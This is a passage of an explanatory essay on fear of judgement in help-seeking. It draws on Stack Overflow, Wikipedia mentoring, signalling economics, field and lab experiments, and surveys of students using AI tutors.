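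*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) reviews the other trials. On German Wikipedia, 42% of newcomers given a symbolic award were active a month later, compared with 35% of those without one, and they remained more active over the next year. A game-like tutorial made no significant difference. A new homepage with suggested tasks, tested on 244,060 newcomers, got slightly more of them to make a first edit but didn't improve retention. In another study, personal welcome messages seemed to help, while generic invitations seemed to hurt, which may be relevant to a label that looks the same on every newcomer.

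Zhou and colleagues studied a scheme that gives each new account a volunteer mentor. Newcomers write to the mentor on a public page, and about a quarter of their questions never get a reply. The study compared 26,176 newcomers who got a reply with 7,897 similar ones who didn't. In the following two weeks, 22% of those with a reply edited an article, against an estimated 20% without one. The difference was 1.8 percentage points, and it roughly halved when they measured both groups from the same moment. Replies weren't assigned at random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences in newcomers' questions and editing history.

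The benefit also depended on the question. Replies to newcomers asking about rules raised the share who edited by 3.4 percentage points, and replies to specific how-to questions raised it by 2.4. Replies had no detectable effect on newcomers who didn't know what to work on. People edited more when the reply came sooner and stayed closer to what they had asked, so some of the apparent benefit of kindness may come from getting a prompt, relevant answer.

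These results may not carry over fully to a programming forum. People who join Wikipedia usually want to edit, so staying is a sign that their first experiences went well, whereas someone may leave Stack Overflow just because the first answer solved their problem.

### Private help or a kinder audience

On Stack Overflow, helping people before they posted appears to have done more than asking the audience to be nice. The label changed comments by about 1% for a few weeks. Ford's mentors, the guided form and Staging Ground were all associated with better-received questions, and a randomised test supports this for the form. One likely reason is that the label relied on thousands of regulars noticing it and making an effort each time, while a better draft gives them less to correct. Private review also addresses the problem Chipps identified, because only a few people see and criticise the first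 attempt.

But Santos and colleagues measured whether newcomers came back, while the company's reports on its forms, Staging Ground and the Question Assistant cover what happened to the questions. A private reviewer might improve questions a lot and still keep no more people than the label did. No one gave the same advice privately to some novices and publicly to others, so the benefit may come entirely from the advice. The Teahouse suggests that a public space can work if the people in it want to help beginners.

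These reforms also reached only people who had already begun to ask. Someone who reads a few harsh comments and decides never to click "Ask Question" never reaches a mentor, a form or a reviewer. freeCodeCamp, a free online programming school, has instead put help inside its lessons. In November 2026 it launched Socrates, an AI tool that looks at a learner's code and gives hints, drawing first on hints that staff and volunteers had written. *Introducing Socrates and the New freeCodeCamp Forum* (Larson, 2026) announced at the same time that the school's forum would now be for discussion rather than questions and answers.

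## Whether fear of judgement is what stops people asking

The women Ford and colleagues interviewed named fear of criticism alongside many practical barriers, but interviews capture only the reasons people know about and are willing to give. Experimenters can test for fear of judgement more directly by offering help to people who are struggling with a task and varying who will find out if they take it. If this fear keeps people quiet, they should ask more when nobody is watching, and more when a question would reveal less about them.

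### What a question gives away

Economists call an action a signal when other people use it to infer something they can't observe. An audience can't observe how good a programmer is, but it can observe that she asked a question. The reputation she expects to lose by asking is the signalling cost, and she will ask only if

value of the answer > effort of asking + expected loss of reputation

The loss depends on who else asks. Take an invented class of 100 people, 30 of them weak programmers and 70 strong. The audience knows these proportions but not who is which. In a given week 80% of the weak members ask a question and 20% of the strong ones do, which makes 24 weak askers and 14 strong askers. Someone who hears a question, and knows nothing else about the person asking, can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that she is weak:

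P(weak, given that she asks) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

The estimated chance that she is weak starts at 30%. If she stays silent, she is one of 62 quiet people, 6 of whom are weak, so the estimate drops to about 10%. If she asks, it is about 53 percentage points higher than if she stays silent.

Suppose the student with the `input()` error would mind being thought certainly weak, instead of certainly strong, as much as losing an hour's work. The harm to her reputation from asking is then equivalent to losing 53% of an hour, or about 32 minutes. If the question takes 10 minutes to write and an answer would save her 40, she stays silent, because the 40 minutes saved are less than the combined 42 minutes lost. With no audience, she would ask and save a net 30 minutes.

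If weak and strong students ask equally often, asking a question doesn't indicate that someone is weak. In a class of 100 with 30 weak students, if half of each group asks, 15 of the 50 askers are weak, the same 30% as in the whole class. A teacher could get close to this by having every student hand in one question a week, although this would work less well once people started comparing the questions.

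Conversely, if the strong members become shyer and only 5% of them ask, the chance that an asker is weak rises to 87%. Asking then makes anyone look weaker, including the strong members who were still willing to ask, so a class can stop asking questions even if nobody has been unkind.

The example omits several factors. People in a seminar notice who never speaks, but nobody on Stack Overflow notices who hasn't posted, so readers' estimate of her stays at 30% if she doesn't ask. Asking there would raise it to 63%, which on the same assumptions matters to her as much as about 20 minutes of her time, so she would just about ask. But the page stays up for years and many more people see it. Readers also judge what she asks, and the `input()` error points to a beginner far more strongly than a question about a fault in Python itself would.

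Many novices are afraid to ask questions even though they should have little to lose. If everyone already knows that a student is in her third week, a beginner's question tells them almost nothing new about her. People with a reputation for competence should have the most to lose. Novices may overestimate the loss, feel that a basic question makes them look slow even for a beginner, or dislike exposing a weakness whether or not anyone learns from it.

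### Signalling and shame

The economists Arun Chandrasekhar, Benjamin Golub and He Yang separated two of these possibilities in a field experiment in villages in Karnataka, India (*Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, 2018). They paired each "seeker" with an "adviser" who had information that would help the seeker with a task. The seeker then had three days to get it from the adviser.

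The researchers varied why seekers needed information. For some, the need was unrelated to cognitive ability, so visiting the adviser revealed nothing about their ability. For others, the need was linked to ability, so a visit suggested that theirs was low. Among low-ability seekers, the probability of asking was 55% lower when need and ability were linked. This is a relative fall, so if 40 in 100 had asked without the link, for example, about 18 would have asked with it.

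Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang also varied whether the adviser would learn the seeker's ability even if the seeker didn't visit. When the adviser learns it anyway, asking signals nothing more about ability. A low-ability seeker who still holds back must have some other reason, which they call shame. They estimated that signalling was the stronger force overall. Shame was particularly strong between people who were close in the village's social network or of the same caste, while signalling dominated between more distant people.

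This is the strongest evidence that people keep quiet because of what a question would reveal, since linking the need for help to ability changed what a visit implied about the seeker but left the walk to the adviser's house the same. The split between signalling and shame is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how seekers weigh the two. Villagers may also have to live with their neighbours' opinions for decades, unlike Stack Overflow users.

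If the pattern does carry over, privacy will help a student more with strangers than with someone who already knows her. Strangers on a forum resemble the distant pairs, so she would mainly fear revealing what she doesn't know, and posting under a false name should help. A teaching assistant who has marked her work for a term already knows how she is doing, so a question would reveal little. Asking in private wouldn't remove the shame of asking someone who knows her level.

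### Public failure and private help

A laboratory experiment in *Help Seeking* (Shapiro, 1978) shows that people also think about how their failure will look. Shapiro asked participants to judge how neurotic others were and told them, falsely, that they were doing badly. They could improve by consulting a set of guidelines. Shapiro separately varied whether their performance and their use of the guidelines would be visible to others. Participants were most likely to seek help when their performance was public and the help was private.

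Both sides of the rule for asking can explain this. Help is more valuable when other people will see the result, because it may save the person from failing in front of them. Using help also doesn't hurt her reputation if nobody sees her do it. But even private help is less appealing when nobody will see the result, since she can fail unnoticed. The help in Shapiro's experiment was a set of guidelines, so no helper could get annoyed or expect a favour in return, which leaves onlookers as the likely cause.

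A student who has to demonstrate her program to the class, but can ask an AI assistant for help the night before, is in much the same position as the people in Shapiro's study who sought help most readily, because her failure would be public and her request is private. Someone with a broken program at home is in a different position, because nobody knows the program doesn't work until she asks about it on a forum.

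*Can We Chat Privately?* (Moore, Sanders and Looby, 2023) summarises two 1988 studies by the educational psychologists Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp. In one, the students struggling most with their courses were less likely to seek help than those struggling moderately, even though they should have had the most to gain from it. Karabenick and Knapp suggested embarrassment and low self-worth as the reasons. However, the same pattern would appear if these students had given up or were too lost to know what to ask.

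In the other study, Karabenick and Knapp compared help from a person with automated help from a computer. They concluded that the privacy of a computer can lead more people to seek help when they are likely to fail, and they thought the students wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of someone. Students in 1988 probably didn't choose the computer because it explained things better. But using a computer also meant they didn't have to interrupt or thank anyone, and a considerate student with no fear for her reputation might prefer it for those reasons alone.

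Cleavenger and Munyon (2015), in *Overcoming the Help-Seeker's Dilemma*, varied the conditions under which people could ask another human for help. They gave people a work task that was set up to go wrong, let them request help by computer, and timed how long they took to ask. People asked sooner when their anonymity was high, which is consistent with fear of judgement holding them back. They also asked sooner when norms of helping one another were strong, and when their goals depended on one another's success.

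83% of Cleavenger and Munyon's participants asked for help before the work period ended. Fear seems to have delayed many requests without preventing them. A student who waits three days before asking about the `input()` error may still miss her deadline, and a count of people who eventually asked would not show that harm. How quickly participants asked under strong helping norms suggests that a group can provide some of the benefits of anonymity even when its members know who is asking.

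### A helper with a face

A cartoon can make some people feel judged. In an online experiment, 187 people took what they believed was a measure of intelligence (Medical Xpress, 2018). They saw three words, such as "room", "blood" and "salts", and had to find a fourth that went with all of them ("bath"). On the harder problems, a helper on the screen automatically gave them a hint. Some people saw a picture of an ordinary computer, and others saw a computer with a face and a speech bubble.

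Among people who thought of intelligence as fixed, those who got a hint from a helper with a face worried more about what others would think of them. People who believed intelligence can grow were unaffected. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to take help. Those who thought of intelligence as fixed were less likely to take it from a humanlike helper, which lowered their scores.

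Nobody was judging these people through the speech bubble, so their reluctance must have been a reaction to the hint of an audience rather than a sensible calculation about a real one. A plain text box and an assistant with a name, a face and a chatty manner could therefore deter different numbers of people, and designers may undo some of an AI tutor's advantage by making it friendly in the wrong way. However, the effect appeared only in people with one particular belief about ability, in a test that they thought measured their intelligence.

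*For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) compared two groups of 20 people who each had a robot tutor. In one group, the robot changed how it delivered criticism when somebody else was present. In the other, it didn't. People rated the adaptable robot as more aware of their privacy and more socially competent, but it was unclear whether it spared them embarrassment. The plausible effects ranged from less embarrassment to more. One person with the adaptable robot felt no embarrassment "because only i can see the feedback", while another still felt awkward "because i was not alone". With so few people, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

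People also have to believe that a private channel is private. Karabenick and Knapp proposed asking students what they thought about monitoring on shared computers. Moore and colleagues later did something similar, asking 532 students at a large public university in the American South how likely they were to use their library's live chat with staff. They measured how much the students worried about the chat's privacy and, on a five-point scale, how anxious they felt about looking for information.

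Each extra point of anxiety was associated with 32% higher odds of a stronger intention to use the chat, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. But anxious students also worried more about privacy, and each extra point of that worry was associated with 29% lower odds. When Moore and colleagues compared students with equal privacy worries, the increase associated with anxiety grew from 32% to 51%. So the students most drawn to the chat were also the most likely to be put off by the thought of someone keeping the conversation. The survey measured intentions at a single point in time, and people's stated privacy concerns often don't match their behavior. Still, students who heard that prompts from the Massachusetts course chatbot had been published might be more careful about what they typed into their own.

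### When asking makes people look clever

In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer found that people avoid seeking advice because they fear appearing incompetent, and that this fear is often mistaken. In one of their experiments, participants finished a task and then heard from a supposed partner who was about to attempt it. Some partners only said they hoped it had gone well, while others also asked for advice. Participants thought the partners who asked were more competent.

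Asking for advice raised people's opinion of the asker when the task was hard, but not when it was easy. People also thought better of someone who asked them for advice than of someone who asked another person, because they were flattered and took the recognition of their expertise as a sign of good judgement. Asking somebody who knew the subject helped too.

The question about the `input()` error on Stack Overflow meets only one of these conditions, which is that the readers know the subject. They find the problem easy, and a question addressed to everyone doesn't flatter any particular reader. The student would do better to ask a lecturer after class how a language should handle different types of value, but she can't ask that until she knows what a type is.

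These results can be consistent with the signalling model. On a hard task, able people might ask more often than weak ones because they can see where the difficulty lies. Suppose that in the class of 100, 60% of the strong members ask and only 40% of the weak ones. There are then 42 strong askers and 12 weak ones. The chance that a member is weak falls from 30% to 22% for those who ask and rises to 39% for those who stay silent, so silence looks worse than asking. A question that shows what the asker has already worked out may likewise make the asker look more able, which gives novices a selfish reason to do the homework that Raymond and Moen demand.

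The Karnataka experiment and this one also differ in what a request revealed about the person making it. Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang deliberately made the need for help depend on ability, so seekers with low ability were right to think that a visit would reveal it. Here, the partner asked "Do you have any advice?" before starting the task, and had not yet failed at anything. Beginners on programming forums mostly ask "why doesn't this work?" after an hour of trying, which is a very different request.

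Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, not including the advice paper. She denies committing misconduct.

If people overestimate how badly they will come across, kinder experts may not be enough to get them to ask. People stay quiet because they expect to come across badly, and if they never ask, they don't find out that they were wrong. Private help doesn't require them to change their minds about other people.

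### One tutor under two names

In most comparisons of human and AI help, the AI is faster, more patient and available at any hour, so people might prefer it for reasons other than fear of judgement. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, removed these differences by having the same researcher, who had teaching experience, type the replies for both. They told 27 students from two introductory programming courses that they would work with a human tutor in one session and an AI tutor in the other.

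Each session was a text chat of about half an hour. The students read short pieces of Python and explained in plain English what the code did, an exercise their courses hadn't taught. About half worked with the "human" first. The tutor followed the same guidelines each time, with set phrases for common situations and hints that started vague and became more specific. To explain why an AI would take so long to reply, Vu and colleagues told students that it had been slowed down to give them time to reflect.

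For the first ten students, the tutor knew which part they were playing. There was concern that this might affect the teaching, so from the eleventh student onwards both sessions used an account called "Tutor", and the tutor no longer knew which label the student had been given. The tutor's use of supportive or informal language in the chat logs did not change significantly after the switch.

After each session, the students rated the tutor on four scales. "Relatedness" here means a sense of connection with the tutor, and "autonomy support" includes offering choices and understanding the student's point of view.

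| Scale | Maximum | Median, "human" | Median, "AI" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Students rated the "human" higher on three scales and the same as the "AI" on the fourth. Taken singly, the differences in relatedness and enjoyment would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But Vu and colleagues, like Ford and colleagues, used a stricter threshold because they ran several tests. Theirs was 0.0125, and none of the differences met it. The ratings favour the "human" but don't reliably show that students preferred either one, and they don't suggest that students were happier with the "AI".

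The follow-up interviews partly explain this tendency. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them or connect with them. One objected to the "AI" typing "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing. Another had opened the "human" session with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain" and was frustrated when the tutor didn't play along. This student was less bothered when imagining that the "human" was an AI.

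Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One said that with an AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Another was reluctant to "overwhelm the human tutor with a barrage of questions" and felt more comfortable sending several messages in a row to the "AI". This second student was worried about being a burden rather than about looking stupid, though both worries would have reduced the number of questions.

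Some students found the pressure useful. One said that knowing there was a human on the other end made them "try harder", and another felt pressed "to kind of do it right". Supporters of private AI help usually see an audience only as a drawback, but these students might make less effort with an AI tutor if they didn't mind disappointing it.

Five in 27 is 19%, but with so small a group, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 38%. The students had also volunteered knowing that a human would tutor them, and anyone who found that unbearable presumably didn't sign up. Only two expected a C in their course, and the rest expected an A or a B, so the study provides little evidence about the struggling students whom Karabenick and Knapp found least likely to seek help.

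The design isolates the effect of believing that the tutor is a person. The tutor's knowledge, patience and speed were essentially the same under both labels, so they can't explain a consistent difference. The problems did vary, and nine students warned that this might account for their impressions. One student who had rated the "human" much higher attributed this to getting stuck on a problem in the "AI" session.

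Vu and colleagues didn't check whether students believed the labels, and some may not have. Several thought the "human" sounded like an AI, partly because of its enthusiasm and correct punctuation. If they suspected a trick, the real effect of the label could be larger than the ratings suggest. The researcher who had done the tutoring also analysed the interviews, which made it easier to understand what students were referring to but meant that the analysis relied heavily on one person's interpretation.

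Students' accounts of how they wrote also only partly support the worry that people stop formulating questions properly when writing to a machine. Seven said they were more explicit with the "AI" because they expected it to miss things that a person would infer. Three did the opposite. One of these felt a need to organise their thoughts before writing to the "human" but expected the "AI" to do the organising. Fourteen noticed no difference in their behaviour.

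Vu and colleagues didn't measure learning or compare how many questions students asked each tutor. The students' only audience was the tutor, a stranger who would not be marking their coursework. A student asking in front of a class, or on a page that stays public for years, has more to lose than these students had with the tutor labelled "human", so the small difference between the labels doesn't show that an audience matters little.

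Above all, nobody in the study had to decide whether to seek help. The tutor greeted each student, set the problems, responded to the answers and sometimes checked in when a student had been quiet for several minutes. Students who would never have approached a tutor themselves got the same attention as everyone else.

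## Who asks more when the listener is an AI

Outside an experiment like Vu and colleagues', students have to decide whether to ask a question. Supporters of private AI help often claim together that students like a listener who doesn't judge them, that they ask more questions as a result, and that the extra questions come from people who used to stay silent, but each of these claims could be true without the next.

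The total number of questions students ask a chatbot doesn't show who asked them. In a hypothetical class of 100, sixty students each ask a teaching assistant two questions a month, and forty never ask. The course then adds a chatbot, which logs 600 questions in its first month. All 600 could have come from the sixty who already asked, at ten each, which would mean the chatbot gave the other forty no help. But if those forty asked fifteen each, it reached the students who needed it most. In either case, a survey could find that most students liked not being judged.

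Surveys of motives can therefore show little beyond what people like about asking an AI. Researchers would have to vary only whether people are judged, as Vu and colleagues tried to, and count the questions before they could conclude that people ask more because nobody judges them. They would need to know how each person sought help before the AI arrived if they wanted to show that people who used to stay silent now ask.

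### Why people say they ask an AI

Press reports have emphasised freedom from judgement. Al-Sibai's *The Secret Reason So Many College Students Are Relying on AI* describes a survey of 460 American students, published in the journal TechTrends. The students often mentioned anonymity and the absence of judgement as attractions, but the study gave no figures for either. It did report that 40.2% said they used AI for their studies "very frequently".

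Judgement is less prominent in a much larger Australian survey of 6,960 university students, half of whom had sought feedback on their work from AI (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025, *GenAI vs teachers*). The students particularly valued getting AI feedback quickly, at any time and in large amounts. They also found it less negative in tone and felt they were taking less of a personal risk. However, they rated teachers' feedback slightly more helpful and considerably more trustworthy. *Uni students are using AI to 'ask stupid questions'* (de Mello Heredia) introduces the same survey with an imagined student who worries about "looking silly", but the student's tutor may also be unavailable, in which case even a student without that worry would turn to ChatGPT.

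Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 31,000 office workers in 31 countries. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a colleague or manager, 42% named its round-the-clock availability, 30% its speed and quality, and 28% its endless supply of ideas. Fewer named fear of human judgement (17%), the friction of working with colleagues (16%) or the demands of doing so (15%). Microsoft asked for a "primary reason", but the published shares add up to 179%, so people must have been able to choose several. According to Recruiting News Network's *17% of employees who use AI at work*, the question followed one about tasks for which workers had relied more on AI than on a colleague. The 17% is therefore a share of people who had already made that switch, and doesn't show how many workers are afraid to ask.

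Students in a cybersecurity course at an American university also mentioned availability more often than lower social barriers. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied 309 students who used an AI tutor in the course in spring 2025. Of the 293 with valid survey answers, 25 mentioned its availability when comparing it with human teaching assistants in their own words, and eight mentioned lower social barriers. Most mentioned neither, so these counts show what came to mind, not how many students valued each advantage. Students may also have underreported social barriers, because embarrassment is harder to admit than a liking for convenient hours.

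The same person can have both motives. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, interviewed four Chinese pupils preparing for a competitive exam. One said, "I'm scared the teacher will mock me for asking a dumb question." Another liked avoiding "the awkwardness of raising your hand in class", but she mainly wanted to finish her homework quickly. The pupils often asked classmates or selected teachers at school, and turned to search engines and AI at home, where no teacher was present to mock them.

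So convenience is the more common motive, but fear of judgement still matters, because a student who has it may be asking the tutor questions she would never have asked a person. A student who likes the tutor's hours may just be getting an answer on Monday night instead of Tuesday morning.

### Seventy-five conversations each

Students in the cybersecurity course sent the AI tutor 142,526 messages over 15 weeks. The median student sent 353 messages in 75 conversations, or about five conversations a week, which is more often than most people would visit a teaching assistant.

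Some of the messages would have been hard to send to a person. Tompkins and colleagues found nearly 3,000 vague requests, such as "next?", and about 2,100 bare appeals like "can you help me". Stack Overflow's users would have closed either kind of message at once. One student told the tutor, "you are useless", which suggests little worry about being judged.

The count is higher than the number of questions the students asked, though, because in about 22% of messages they only supplied information, for example by pasting in an error. The tutor was also instructed to guide students with questions, which prolongs a conversation. Nobody counted how often the same students went to teaching assistants, so the logs can't show an increase.

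Even if there was one, the absence of judgement may not have caused it. The tutor appeared beside the students' work and automatically received their latest saved file and recent commands, so they didn't have to describe the problem. The effort of asking therefore fell along with the expected loss of reputation, and under the earlier rule both affect whether people ask.

Students who compared the tutor with human assistants mostly thought it was worse:

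| Kind of help | Students who compared | Rated the AI tutor worse |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing up confusion | 226 | 61.1% |
| Understanding concepts | 234 | 58.1% |
| Finding bugs | 224 | 50.4% |

Students who had never gone to an assistant for a particular kind of help could skip that comparison. Depending on the question, 59 to 69 of the 293 students made no comparison. Some may not have needed an assistant, but others may have been too nervous to approach one. The ratings are therefore most likely to leave out the people a private tutor is supposed to help.

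Of the 293 students, 168 stopped using the tutor or used it less as the course went on, and 77 of those said it was bad at the harder challenges. Asking in private is of little use if the tutor can't answer the question. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, so a similar course today might keep more students using it.

### Fear and avoidance

Luik and colleagues came closer to asking who uses AI. In spring 2025, they surveyed 236 students on a university database course in Estonia. One set of questions measured how much students worried that asking for help would hurt their self-esteem, and another measured how much they avoided asking when they needed help.

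Luik and colleagues then used regression to predict how often each student used AI from all the student's characteristics at once. Each characteristic's coefficient estimates how many standard deviations AI use rises when that characteristic rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient for feeling threatened was 0.22. For avoiding help, it was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar for the number of learning activities in which students used AI.

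The −0.08 for avoidance compares students who are equally fearful. Since fear is one of the main reasons for silence, this doesn't mean that silent students in general use AI less. For a student who is one standard deviation above average on both fear and avoidance, and average in everything else, the model predicts AI use about 0.14 standard deviations above average (0.22 − 0.08). So AI may well attract people who stay silent out of fear, though only slightly. People who avoid asking for other reasons, such as indifference to the course, seem no more likely than others to use it.

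Frequent users also tended to spend more hours on the course (coefficient 0.34) and to prefer help that let them solve problems themselves (0.26), which suggests they had not given up on getting help. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the regressions included about 137 students, who reported on themselves at a single point in time. Relying on AI might also make asking a person feel more threatening, which would produce the same correlation.

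Gray and Hobbs had fifteen computing students work through six set tasks with the course assistant Beacon and then fill in a questionnaire. Thirteen agreed that Beacon made it easier to seek help privately, and fourteen thought it could particularly help students with low confidence. Only eight said it reduced their own anxiety when they were unsure about a topic.

One student who had never programmed before university, the kind of person supporters have in mind, told Gray and Hobbs that some of her first-year questions had felt too embarrassing to ask. She thought people would feel freer to ask Beacon than to "go to you". That "you" suggests that her interviewer was a lecturer, so she may have been being polite. The students were also working on tasks the researchers had set, so their use of Beacon doesn't show that they would have turned to it on their own when stuck. Another student warned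 that getting "a massive response" to a small problem could make shy people feel further behind.

International students have additional reasons to stay quiet, such as an accent or unfamiliar customs. Nourian, Callis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI*, surveyed 60 of them and interviewed 14. Speed and availability again came up often, and one interviewee chose AI first because it answered in "5 to 10 seconds". Another said they used AI mainly because a person might get annoyed by repeated questions. A third liked learning how things worked without having to "be a creep and observe how people are doing stuff".

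Even so, the students surveyed mostly preferred advice from people. Of the 56 who used AI to help them adapt, only 11 used it for problems such as stress or loneliness, where fear of judgement might be strongest. Studiosity (2025), which sells study support to universities, reports that 40% of international students regularly used AI for study, compared with 24% of domestic students. Fear of judgement and the need for help with written English could each explain part of that gap.

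The University of Southern California's survey of 1,000 American college students offers some support for the idea that AI reaches isolated students. Briefly's *Students Who Lack Academic Confidence More Likely to Use AI* reports that students who felt less confident in a course, or who didn't engage with their peers, were more likely to turn to AI. But McQuiston (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn*, reports that most students in the survey used AI for executive help, which means getting a task done rather than learning how to do it. Some of the less confident students may have wanted a finished assignment, not an answer to a question they were afraid to ask.

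Other surveys suggest that people remain the first choice for many students. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students at several institutions, students ranked AI behind online search and friends as a source of help. D2L's *Students and ChatGPT* quotes survey researcher Catherine Shaw as saying that students struggling with a concept preferred peers, instructors and teaching assistants, and would even try the course software before a chatbot. These overall preferences could hide a minority who have no friends on the course and don't dare approach the instructor.

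### Pupils who left the tutor alone

Several schools have found that struggling pupils do not eagerly use a private tutor when the school provides one, which suggests that fear of judgement is not the main reason they stay quiet.

In a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, described by the education news site Chalkbeat, the economist Philip Oreopoulos worked with the school district to randomly assign low-performing pupils to use Khan Academy, a website of free lessons, during the school day. They could also consult its AI tutor, Khanmigo, but rarely did. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, conceded that the tutor had been "a non-event" for many students. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compares it to a helper who waits at the back of a classroom for pupils to come over, which he says some will do but most won't.

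A study in two other school districts, both serving many poor families, also recorded who logged on. NSSA's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that use was too low to show whether the AI learning platform worked. According to Spill, which reposted the article, children in one district's after-school programme averaged about two minutes a week on the platform alone and three with a human tutor. In the other district, younger children averaged a little over five minutes alone and almost ten with a tutor. Children who logged on were more likely to be doing well already and less likely to have been identified for special education.

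The researchers don't know why so many children stayed away. At least some of this was literacy practice for young children, so we can't infer much from it about adults with a programming error. But some of the children, like some novice programmers, may not have realised that they needed help. Khan made a similar point about pupils who don't know enough to ask a question. Removing the audience helps only those who are holding back a question. The minutes also rose when a person was present, so some children seem to have found an adult encouraging rather than threatening.

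### Men, women and AI

On Stack Overflow, discomfort with strangers and the size of the community troubled women more than men. An AI assistant removes both barriers, but *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Stone, 2025), a survey of 733 undergraduates, found that men reported more involvement with AI than women did. Luik and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women and describe earlier results as mixed.

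Women could use AI less than men and still ask a much larger share of the questions put to AI than of those on Stack Overflow, so a gap in men's favour would not prove that privacy does nothing for women. In the 2016 paper that The Register cited, women made up only 5.8% of Stack Overflow's active contributors. About a third of Luik and colleagues' respondents were women, and if they used AI about as often as the men, they accounted for roughly a third of the use on that course. The two groups are too different for a strict comparison, since one is students on a compulsory or elective course and the other is programmers worldwide.

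Women may also be judged more harshly than men for using AI where others can see. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to rate a piece of code and its writer. Everyone saw the same code, but some believed the writer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and for older workers. A woman who expects this penalty has a reason to avoid AI, or to under-report her use of it in a survey.

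### When someone can read the chat

A course tutor is less private than it feels if a teacher can read the log. Students in the cybersecurity course had to let researchers collect and analyse their conversations before they could use the tutor. Of the 720 enrolled students, 309 were in the study, and anyone who disliked being recorded had a reason to stay out. Those who used the tutor seemed relaxed about privacy, since they could stop it from seeing their files and commands but rarely did.

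Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 Chinese secondary pupils what an AI mathematics tutor should be allowed to know about them:

| Information | Pupils willing to let the tutor use it |
|---|---|
| The steps in their working | 74.5% |
| The mistakes they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |

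Pupils were much more willing to let the tutor use information about the problem than information about themselves. Their willingness to let it use their mistakes is a little surprising, since a frightened student would most want to hide those. But Li and colleagues asked what the tutor could use, not what it could pass on, and pupils might have answered differently if their teacher was going to see the mistakes. Only 3.6% preferred an AI tutor to a human one, while 54.4% were happy with either, so few seemed to want to avoid people.

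International students told Nourian and colleagues that they worried about what might happen to their data, especially if it could affect their visas. For them, asking an AI out of classmates' hearing may be riskier than asking an awkward question in class and being judged by the teacher.

Lecturers still need some view of the logs to learn from private questions. A course could show them how many students asked about each topic without identifying the students. That would preserve most of the students' privacy, except in a class so small that everyone could guess who had asked.

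### The price of being seen with an AI

People also judge others for using AI at all. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with a total of 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and people did think less of those who used it.

In one experiment in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), people who imagined getting help from AI expected to seem lazier, less diligent and less competent than people who imagined getting help elsewhere did. In another, participants judged employees who used AI to be lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI hired AI users less often.

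*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a Fuqua School of Business podcast with the three researchers, adds that people judge AI users more harshly than those who seek help from a colleague. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI protects a person's reputation. Someone who asks either one admits to not knowing something, but someone who asks an AI may also appear to be avoiding the work.

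However, colleagues always know when you ask them a question, but they may never learn that you asked an AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that you lose ten points of reputation by asking a colleague and fifteen by being seen to use AI. If colleagues discover one AI question in five, the expected loss from asking an AI is only three points (0.2 × 15). AI becomes the riskier choice only if they discover more than two in three. The penalty therefore gives people more reason to hide their AI use than to give it up.

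The penalty also depends on the task and on who is judging. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, it disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy. Both findings suggest that the penalty will shrink as more people use AI, especially in programming. This doesn't apply to beginners on courses that forbid AI, because the lecturer's disapproval is official.

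### Practice for asking people, or a substitute

If asking an AI in private builds confidence, beginners may go on to ask people more questions. Students and staff who tried Beacon described it as a first step before going to a lecturer. A beginner who has learned from an AI what a type is can ask a lecturer a much better question, and people tend to think well of someone who asks for advice on a hard problem. But Gray and Hobbs didn't follow the students afterwards, so the students may never have gone on to ask a lecturer.

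A few students in the cybersecurity course did move from the AI to people. Thirteen who stopped or reduced their use of the tutor said they had switched to other resources, commonly the course's Discord server or another AI. One became more active on Discord and found it "much more useful and constructive". This student left the tutor because it wasn't helpful enough, not because it had made asking people less frightening. As AI tutors improve, fewer students will have that reason to turn to one another.

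Some students report the opposite change. In Studiosity's survey, 21% of students with failing grades and 20% of those with the highest grades said they interacted much less with teachers and peers because they used AI. These were the largest shares of any grade group. High achievers may need less help from others, while failing students may be losing contact they need. The survey relies on students' own explanations, and Studiosity has a commercial interest in persuading universities that general chatbots are not enough.

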